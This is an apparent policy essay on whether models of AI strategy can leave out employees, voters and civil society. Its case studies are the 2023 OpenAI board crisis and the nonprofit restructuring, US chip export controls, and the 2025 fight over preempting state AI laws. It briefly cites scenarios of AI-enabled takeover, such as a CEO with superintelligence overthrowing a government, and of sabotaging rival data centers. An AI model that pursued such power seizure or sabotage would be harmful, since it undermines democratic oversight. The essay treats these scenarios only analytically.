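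A review in the law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal research, where training a better language model is invention, building a research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Only the first step happens inside a frontier lab. The later steps depend on firms, professional bodies, insurers and courts, which tend to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which 11% of doctors in 2023, and 12% in 2024, asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. They also note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

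If this is right, the second form of the speed argument fails, because the omitted actors have years to respond, and people at work will do much of the responding. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. They don't expect such improvement to produce superintelligence, because they think the real bottlenecks lie outside the technology. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that a gradual start doesn't show that the rest will be gradual.

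The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. When the danger comes from hospitals or banks misusing AI, slow adoption gives everyone time to respond. In *AI 2027*, the danger grows inside a company that uses each AI to build the next one and keeps the best ones to itself, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't delay it.

Diffusion is also irrelevant to who runs a lab. Aschenbrenner says that special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". The obvious case is OpenAI in November 2023.

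### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors, whose returns were capped, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board's duty was to make sure AGI benefited humanity, not to make money for shareholders. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

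On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no details. Microsoft found out minutes before the announcement. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, the president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Several senior researchers then resigned too.

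On Saturday, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and Microsoft supported them. The directors started talking to him.

On Sunday, Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the directors appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

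On Monday, employees published a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed by that morning, and the number soon passed 700. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

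Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. As a compromise, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman and Brockman gave up their seats for the time being. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman also accepted an investigation by outside lawyers. It concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

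The staff had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him. When the board acted, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. The sale would fail if the company fell apart. Toner later said that employees had also heard that the company would collapse without Altman, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. For these reasons, the 700 signatures are weak evidence of what the staff thought of the board's concerns. They do show that the staff would rather leave than work for that board, or at least wanted the board to believe so.

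### Would Microsoft have been enough?

Microsoft might seem to have won this fight and merely used the employees to do it. If so, the employees weren't pivotal, and a model that contained only companies would have predicted the outcome well.

The order of events suggests that investor pressure alone did not decide the outcome. Microsoft and the other investors had been pressing the board since Saturday, and it still hired Shear on Sunday night. Investors couldn't outvote the directors, and OpenAI had warned them in writing that its duty to its mission came before their profits. Between Sunday night and Tuesday night, Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and nearly all of them threatened to accept.

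The staff and Microsoft were probably both pivotal, because neither the staff's threat to leave nor Microsoft's offer to hire them would have worked as well alone. The offer was a serious threat only because the staff were willing to take it. The staff's threat was believable because Microsoft had the money and computing power to let them continue their work almost at once. Without Microsoft, 700 people would have had to scatter among rival companies.

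Microsoft had one source of leverage that didn't depend on the staff. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft could have tried to restrict its access. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to do this, and it would have damaged Microsoft's own products, many of which ran on OpenAI's models. Restricting access might have worked over several weeks, so Altman might still have returned if the staff had not backed him, but probably not by Tuesday.

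Defenders of labs-and-states models have a better reply. These models usually treat a lab as a single player that wants to win, and OpenAI was behaving like one by the end of the week. Its directors had tried to put something else ahead of growth, and those with a financial interest in growth had joined together to stop them. A modeler could have ignored the board, the charter and the employees, assumed that OpenAI would keep racing, and predicted the outcome correctly.

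I don't think this removes the need to know about the staff. The prediction came true because the employees' interests happened to match the investors'. If the same 700 people had threatened to quit unless OpenAI slowed down, the single-player model would have failed badly. Their reaction was also hard to foresee. Sutskever, who had worked with them for years, testified in a 2025 deposition that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. If he couldn't predict their reaction, an outside modeler would have struggled to.

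Voters and civil society had no part in these decisions. The nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, but the only people in the negotiations who arguably represented humanity were the directors who lost. No court or legislature acted either. Britain's competition regulator asked for comments on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI on December 8, more than two weeks after Altman's return. It didn't rule until March 2025, when it found that the partnership didn't qualify for a merger investigation. On this evidence, the speed argument is right about outsiders and single decisions but wrong about workers.

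### A year of argument over the nonprofit

Investors had learned from the crisis that a few directors with no financial stake in the company could put investments at risk overnight. In September 2024, news broke that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, and the company set out the plan that December. The for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and it would run OpenAI. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

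Investors pressed for this too. When the Japanese company SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, it reserved the right to cut its contribution if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

But OpenAI couldn't carry out this decision in a weekend. A charity's assets have to serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that requirement. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so those states' attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could each sue to stop the restructuring. Both are elected, and people who had no influence over the outcome in November 2023 could now press them to do so.

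Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged Bonta to investigate OpenAI in January 2024. A year later, a coalition of California nonprofits and foundations, including the San Francisco Foundation, began pressing him to protect the charity's assets. By April 2025 it had more than 50 member organisations and was asking him to halt the restructuring. The coalition wanted OpenAI to transfer the full market value of those assets to a charity independent of the company. California had a precedent from the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit business and about $3 billion went to two new health foundations.

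*Not For Private Gain*, a separate open letter that April from former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. The difference between the two campaigns matters for judging who won. The coalition could have accepted a separation at the right price, while the letter's signers thought no price would make up for losing control over AGI.

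On May 5, 2025, OpenAI gave up the central part of its plan. The for-profit business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. This is unusually good evidence because the company had published a different plan four months earlier, changed course before anyone forced it to, and explained why.

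The final terms came on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The attorneys general obtained several promises about safety in return for not opposing the deal. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model.

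| | November 2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What was at stake | Who runs OpenAI | Whether the nonprofit controls OpenAI |
| Time taken | Less than five days | About 13 months from the first reports to the final terms |
| Whose consent OpenAI needed | The board's | The board's, and in practice that of two attorneys general |
| Staff | Threatened to leave together | A few former employees campaigned |
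| Civil society | No part | Petitioned the attorneys general |
| Result | Altman returned | The nonprofit kept formal control |

The coalition didn't get what it had asked for. No independent charity received the full value of the nonprofit's assets. The foundation that holds the shares has almost the same directors as the company it is supposed to control, so it is hard to imagine the two disagreeing. The nonprofit also lost its claim to all profits above the old cap on investors' returns. That claim might have been worth nothing or, if OpenAI does build AGI, more than everything else put together.

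The coalition also may not have been pivotal even to the part of the result that it might have welcomed. Jennings and Bonta had both begun asking OpenAI about its plans in late 2024, before the coalition's first letter. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab, was suing to stop the restructuring, and in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block it immediately but offered him an early trial. The attorneys general were probably pivotal, and the nonprofits may have made them firmer. OpenAI seems to have taken the nonprofits seriously, since as part of its defense against Musk it subpoenaed several groups that had criticised the restructuring, asking whether he was funding them.

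This case fits a labs-and-states model poorly, even though attorneys general are part of government. The governments in such models are national ones that worry about China, but the officials who mattered here were enforcing charity law, and Washington had no visible part in the outcome. A modeler could add a parameter for the legal difficulty of removing the nonprofit, but it would probably have been hard to estimate, because even OpenAI, which presumably had excellent lawyers, announced a plan in December that it abandoned in May.

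### Acting in days and acting in months

How quickly OpenAI made each decision had little to do with how quickly AI was advancing. The board could dismiss Altman at noon on a Friday in 2023 because it needed nobody else's permission. It couldn't give up the nonprofit's control without satisfying two state officials, so that decision had to wait for them. A legislature that wanted outsiders to have a say in the release of powerful models could likewise require a lab to get outside approval first. The lab would object that waiting was dangerous, and in a crisis like the one Aschenbrenner describes, it might be right.

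Without such a rule, only a few kinds of people and organizations can act within days. In 2023 they were directors, executives, employees and the company that supplied the compute. A president or a journalist with a source inside the lab could also act that quickly. Courts, coalitions, regulators and voters usually need months, but they can still influence a quick decision by settling in advance who will make it and on what grounds, as the attorneys general tried to do with the safety committee. However, the old nonprofit board was the same kind of arrangement, and it lost in November 2023 despite having the legal power to win. A committee that stops a valuable release will face pressure from the same employees and investors.

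The employees may not keep this power. OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff in 2023. In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute much by June 2027, and losing all of them would only halve the speed of research. Aschenbrenner similarly says in a footnote that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would already be doing most of their work. Employees could still embarrass a lab or leak its secrets, which may be why the protests in *AI 2027* still save the chief executive in October, but threatening to resign would no longer work. If the fast scenarios are right, the one omitted group that has shown it can act within days will lose most of its leverage when the decisions matter most.

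## Concentrated ownership: export controls on AI chips

A lab whose AI systems could do its research might not need many employees, but it would still need chips, buildings and electricity. The argument from compute is that few companies can pay for frontier training and few suppliers make the chips, so few actors can build or block frontier AI, and a model of AI strategy needs to include only those actors.

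### From few chips to few players

The premises are well supported. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course for $770 billion over the year.

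The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues write that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Nvidia, which designs chips that TSMC makes, had over 90% of the market for the type of chip that most data centers use for AI.

Sastry and colleagues think compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is excludable, because two people can't use the same chip at the same moment and whoever holds the chip can unplug it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. It is also detectable, because tens of thousands of chips need a large building and a lot of power, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed.

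Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs, so a newcomer with enough money could in principle rent some of the rest. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, even as the cost of being first keeps rising. Concentrated ownership is therefore a better guide to who will build the most capable model next year than to who will be able to build today's model in five years.

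The step from "few can build" to "few can block" is weaker, because a lab also depends on local permits and skilled people, so people who don't own data centers may also be able to block it. Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that Google pulled out of Project Maven, a military AI contract, after its employees protested.

### Deterrence among states

The deterrence theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on the same premise. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, the scarce material that decided who could have nuclear weapons. A bid for superintelligence would need a huge data center that satellites could see and missiles could reach. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Because such a project is easy to sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff they call Mutual Assured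 AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The attacker could escalate from spying to secretly corrupting a training run, then to openly hacking the cooling or power systems, and would bomb the data center only if everything else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues say this requires no long treaty negotiations, because states only have to recognize their situation. In their account, ordinary people appear as city dwellers, whom planners should keep away from likely targets, and as insiders whom a foreign agency might extort into sabotage.

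*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it, and could lead to war. If labs learned to protect themselves from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, making deterrence very unstable. A threat to bomb a data center also deters only if the rival believes the leader making it could survive the reaction at home, so the theory may need to account for the public.

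Nobody has tested MAIM, which depends mainly on data centers being easy to find and attack. Export controls depend on being able to keep chips from particular users, which the United States has been testing since 2022.

### Four years of chip controls

| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stop sales of the most powerful AI chips to China without a license | Commerce Department under President Biden |
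| October 2023 | Extend the controls to slower chips designed to escape them | Commerce Department under Biden |
| January 2025 | Limit chip exports to most of the world (the "diffusion rule") | Commerce Department under Biden |
| April 2025 | Require a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China | Trump administration |
| May 2025 | Drop the diffusion rule | Commerce Department under President Trump |
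| July 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 again | Trump administration |
| December 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 | Trump |
| November 2026 | Restrict the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies | Treasury Department and National Security Council |
| December 2026 | Clear three chip bills for the annual defense package | Leaders of Congress and the relevant committees |

Nvidia responded to the first controls by designing slower chips, just within the limits, for Chinese customers. In July 2023, the heads of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm lobbied officials in Washington against tighter rules, but the Biden administration tightened them anyway. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was even slower.

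The diffusion rule was much broader. Close allies could buy freely, China and a few other countries could buy nothing, and everyone else faced a cap. The AI lab Anthropic supported the rule and Nvidia opposed it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. It put nothing in the rule's place, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes.

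The government reversed its policy on the H20 faster. After the administration stopped sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took his case to Trump, and in July the company said the government had promised it licenses. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. About twenty former officials and security experts had written to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to block H20 sales. He didn't, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few.

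Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Huang had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China would only help their Chinese competitors. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he still held that view a year later, when he told senators that a market lost to China could never be won back. The argument is serious because the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would gain customers and experience if Nvidia left.

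In January 2026, the Commerce Department began judging applications to export the chips to China on their merits instead of presuming it would deny them. Chinese customers could get at most half as many chips as American customers. The chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they arrived there on the way to China.

Congress had been considering the opposite approach in the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but it dropped the bill from the defense package at the end of 2025. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against the bill with the White House's support. Senator Jim Banks, who had championed the bill, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the effort.

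### What the licenses let through

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that other agencies sometimes objected.

By May 11, 2026, the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. These figures come from a House committee and appear in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 Elon Musk's lab, SpaceXAI, used the equivalent of 615,000 H100s and OpenAI used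 the equivalent of 1.74 million. The H100 is an earlier Nvidia chip with about the same processing speed as the H200, so if all the approved chips had reached one Chinese lab, it would have had more compute than SpaceXAI used that December.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. But Beijing was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers, and Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s but didn't explain why.

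Other chips reached China without permission. In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026) reports that Huang admitted to senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, says billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China.

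Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. The October 2023 rule covered exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether that included renting out computing time, and data centers spread through Malaysia and Singapore. Excludability is therefore weaker in practice than on paper, because a government can keep a chip from a particular buyer but has much more trouble tracking it through resellers and rented servers. This is a problem for the claim that Washington can simply shut down Chinese AI. It doesn't help the omitted actors, though, since smuggled chips give Chinese companies more compute without giving voters more influence.

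### November and December 2026

Policy changed within a few weeks. In early November, Jensen Huang resigned after admitting to several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence and were investigating Megaspeed for smuggling. Beijing has denied that she is a spy, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days later, at Trump's insistence.

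While he was out, the government restricted the rental of AI chips. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), contains the odd statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Kessler's bureau is part of the Commerce Department, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already complained publicly that Commerce was too slow to act against Megaspeed.

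The new rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that will rent Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. It also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this power. Congress never passed the bill, so a court might find that the bureau has exceeded its authority.

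On December 3, the day Huang testified in the Senate, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the defense package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

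### Looking for the public

There is no good evidence that voters, unions or civil society changed any of these decisions. Presidents, officials and legislators made them, and most of the lobbying that reporters have described came from companies. The experts who wrote to Lutnick about the H20 did not succeed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has campaigned for tougher chip laws and may have helped keep the bills alive. Such lobbying often leaves little trace, so its influence could be larger than it looks. But senators such as Banks had their own reasons for wanting to keep chips from China.

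Voters may have indirectly affected the December bills. In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that this gave Republican leaders a reason to pass their own version while they could. In July, however, Beijing had already denounced the plan to put the three measures in the defense package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), so the election may have sped up the bills but didn't put them on the agenda.

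The press has a stronger claim, because reports about Huang's private life helped to remove, for a time, the most effective opponent of chip controls. But the rule on renting is 132 pages long, and officials can't have written all of it in the week after he resigned. The scandal more likely settled an existing argument between the Treasury and Commerce.

Export controls on AI chips are the best case for the argument from compute. A modeler who ignored the public would have missed very little in four years of decisions about the most important input to frontier AI.

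Concentration may not be the main reason outsiders could not block the November rule. Congress had given them no way to do so. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. The rule took effect on the day the government published it, and the public then had 60 days to comment. The same chips are just as concentrated when a company wants to install them in an American town, but there a zoning board may have to agree.

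### A company between two governments

The chip decisions fit much less well into models that contain only labs and states, because Nvidia is neither. It sells to many of the competitors and earns more when they compete harder.

In 2026, the United States licensed nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, and the Chinese government kept many of them out. Neither decision fits a simple model of two states competing for compute, which would predict that the United States withholds its best available chips and that China takes every chip it can get. The model is fairly easy to adjust to explain China's decision, since a government that expects a long race may accept fewer chips now to build an industry that the United States can't cut off.

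The American half is harder to explain without Nvidia. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and eight months later it allowed sales of the far more powerful H200. Trump had other motives, including the tariff revenue and his talks with China's president, Xi Jinping. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* treats the H200 decision as a sign of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's close relationship with Trump, and the timing is consistent with that. Nvidia was probably pivotal, but its influence had limits, since Trump never agreed to its request to sell Blackwell chips to China.

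A modeler could try to represent all this by adding a payoff to the American government for each chip sold. That payoff would have had to rise when Huang gained influence with the president and fall when he lost the confidence of Congress, even though the rivalry with China changed little. To set it in advance, the modeler would have needed a theory of what Nvidia wanted and how well it could lobby.

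Nvidia also carried messages between the US government and Chinese tech companies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. In early 2026, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its planned conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for edits, and Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with American agencies. It isn't clear whether the department changed anything as a result.

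Less is known about Nvidia's dealings with Beijing. Huang met China's commerce minister in July 2025, and two weeks later the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20. If Nvidia was bargaining for access to the Chinese market, the chips waiting in Hong Kong suggest that it had little success. Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026), which they found hard to believe.

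Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that if governments took more control of compute, corporations might try to use that power for their own ends. The argument from compute implies that whoever controls the supply of chips will matter, so Nvidia's influence is no surprise. But it also implies a different list of players from the usual one. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Someone who took the argument seriously would add those companies, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to the model before a second or third lab.

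## Low salience: the fight over barring state AI laws

Few voters were paying attention while Nvidia lobbied over chip exports. According to the argument from salience, governments make most decisions about frontier AI with similarly little public attention, so politicians can listen to the companies and a modeler can leave voters out of the model.

The fight over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, tests the argument that companies win when voters aren't paying attention. Since 2025, the Trump administration and most of the big AI companies have wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of AI. Most voters have been focused on other issues, so if the argument is right, the companies should have won.

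### Quiet politics

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) returns to a theory from his 2011 book on business power. The public has a limited attention span, so voters can discipline a government only on the few issues they are following. On everything else, officials deal mainly with organised interests, which Culpepper calls quiet politics. Business usually does best in quiet politics because it has easy access to officials and knows things they need to know. A government might, for example, leave the rules on corporate takeovers to a committee of experts, many of them company managers.

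Frontier AI looks ideal for low-salience politics. A legislator who wants to regulate the most powerful models has to decide how much computing power makes a model powerful, which tests to require and what counts as failing them. The people who know most about these questions work for the labs.

But Culpepper doesn't think business always wins. Groups with less money can win if they get the media to cover an issue, because a government behaves differently when it thinks voters are watching. Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay even though they were united, but won one on inheritance tax by persuading people that the tax would put small firms out of business. Denmark's powerful unions are also good at working quietly. So the theory predicts that organised groups win when salience is low, and a modeler still has to find out which groups are organised.

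### What people want and what they vote on

Pollsters such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center have asked Americans about AI for years. The most detailed source from before the 2026 midterms on how much AI affects their vote is Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, published on October 8, 2026.

| Survey | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2023 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited |
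| Pew, August 2024 | Will the government go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Pew, fall 2026 | How important is AI to your vote for Congress? | 44% of registered voters said "very important" |

Only the last question measures salience. AI ranked 11th out of 16 issues, and 84% of voters said the economy was very important. Similar issues led other polls that fall. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's survey. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

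A score of 44% isn't negligible, since gun policy scored 45% and abortion 46%, and few politicians think they can ignore voters on either. The difference is that some people vote only on guns or abortion. Pew's question can't identify these voters because respondents can call any number of issues very important. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2024 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly anyone mentioned AI.

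AI has probably become more salient since then. Pew's list of issues for the 2024 election didn't include it. By 2026, 54% of voters supporting Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those supporting Republicans, and a November exit poll put AI and data centers combined much higher.

But these voters may not have been thinking about frontier AI. "AI" can mean a chatbot that a child talks to or a data center that raises the electricity bill. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation in which human extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. A politician could address all of these voters' concerns without limiting what the labs train.

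### The case for keeping it quiet

People who worried about AI catastrophe used to assume that almost nobody else would, and in many of their scenarios society noticed the danger too late or soon forgot about it. By the end of 2023, that looked doubtful. Biden had issued his executive order on AI, Britain had hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, and leading scientists had signed a public statement about extinction, all before AI had done much harm. Someone impressed by these events could reasonably expect governments to regulate AI without a mass campaign. They would then worry mainly about bad regulation, and it would make sense to help officials write good rules rather than rouse the public.

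That optimism was half right. Trump revoked Biden's order, and by early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. But several states had acted, and the public was paying attention.

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht also wants less public attention, but because he thinks high salience makes AI policy volatile. He expects that once people fear AI will take their jobs, they will blame it for any rise in unemployment, whatever the cause. Politicians will attach AI to causes they already have, as Senator Bernie Sanders has done with his campaign against corporate power. Policy will then depend on how people feel about the economy, and much less on what AI is doing.

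Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure. Congress won't redistribute a lot of money to displaced workers unless voters demand it. But frontier safety rules and international treaties require precision, and a rule that is roughly right can do more harm than good. He fears, for example, that heavy-handed regulation would encourage labs to use their most powerful systems internally instead of releasing them. He wants industry and its critics to use their political spending to keep such issues out of campaigns while officials look for a compromise.

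One objection is that experts and companies shouldn't decide something so important while the public isn't paying attention. Leicht says this keeps him up at night, but he answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can then judge the result. He would give the representatives until at least the next presidential election.

That is normal in a republic, but it depends on voters being able to reverse what they don't like. They can repeal a reporting requirement in 2029, but they can't reverse the arrival of superintelligence if it comes before the election, as in *AI 2027*. Culpepper would also expect companies to do best in the kind of low-salience negotiation Leicht describes. Leicht replies that supporters of regulation now have plenty of money and good connections in Washington, unlike the small charities that once fought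 the tobacco industry.

His argument doesn't justify leaving the public out of a model. He wants to delay public attention because he assumes it would change policy. He also tells companies to compromise now because refusing will provoke a populist campaign and harsher rules later. A company that takes this advice is acting on how it expects voters to react.

Many advocates want to raise salience instead. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger groups. He thinks people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and that these complaints and the risk of extinction both come from companies that answer to nobody. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. Leicht worries that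 a movement built around everyone's complaints would drop the unusual one about extinction.

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay that leans toward persuading policymakers, points out that governments handle asteroids and biological weapons without popular demand. Export controls on chips would be another example. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael (2026) estimates that 70% of the work of his organisation, the French Center for AI Safety, is invisible to outsiders, such as private memos to a single official. But he admits that such access can vanish on election day, while public pressure is slower but more durable.

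### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. A clause in it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Hardly anyone had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

The proposed ban on state AI laws drew little public attention, and the industry had good reason to expect it to pass. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly lobbied for the ban, and the administration supported it. Anthropic stood out among the leading labs because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the *New York Times*. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could pass with a simple majority under budget rules.

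But the people the ban threatened were also well organised. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against it, followed by about 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. Other opponents included child-safety groups, unions and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and host of the podcast *War Room*. Leicht describes the coalition as "everything from artists in Nashville to doomers on War Room".

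The Nashville artists mattered because of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. Critics said the exemptions were too weak, and the next day she abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

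That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he knew he had lost. Democrats needed only four Republicans to join them, and two days earlier the compromise had seemed likely to pass. Even so, it is striking that only one of his 99 colleagues voted to keep a ban that the industry and the White House wanted. Some of the others probably didn't want to defend such a vote to parents at home, although there is no direct evidence of this.

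The public was focused that week on tax cuts and Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, so high salience can't explain the result. Culpepper's theory can explain it if state governments count as an organised interest. Attorneys general know a lot about consumer protection, and governors can always reach senators directly.

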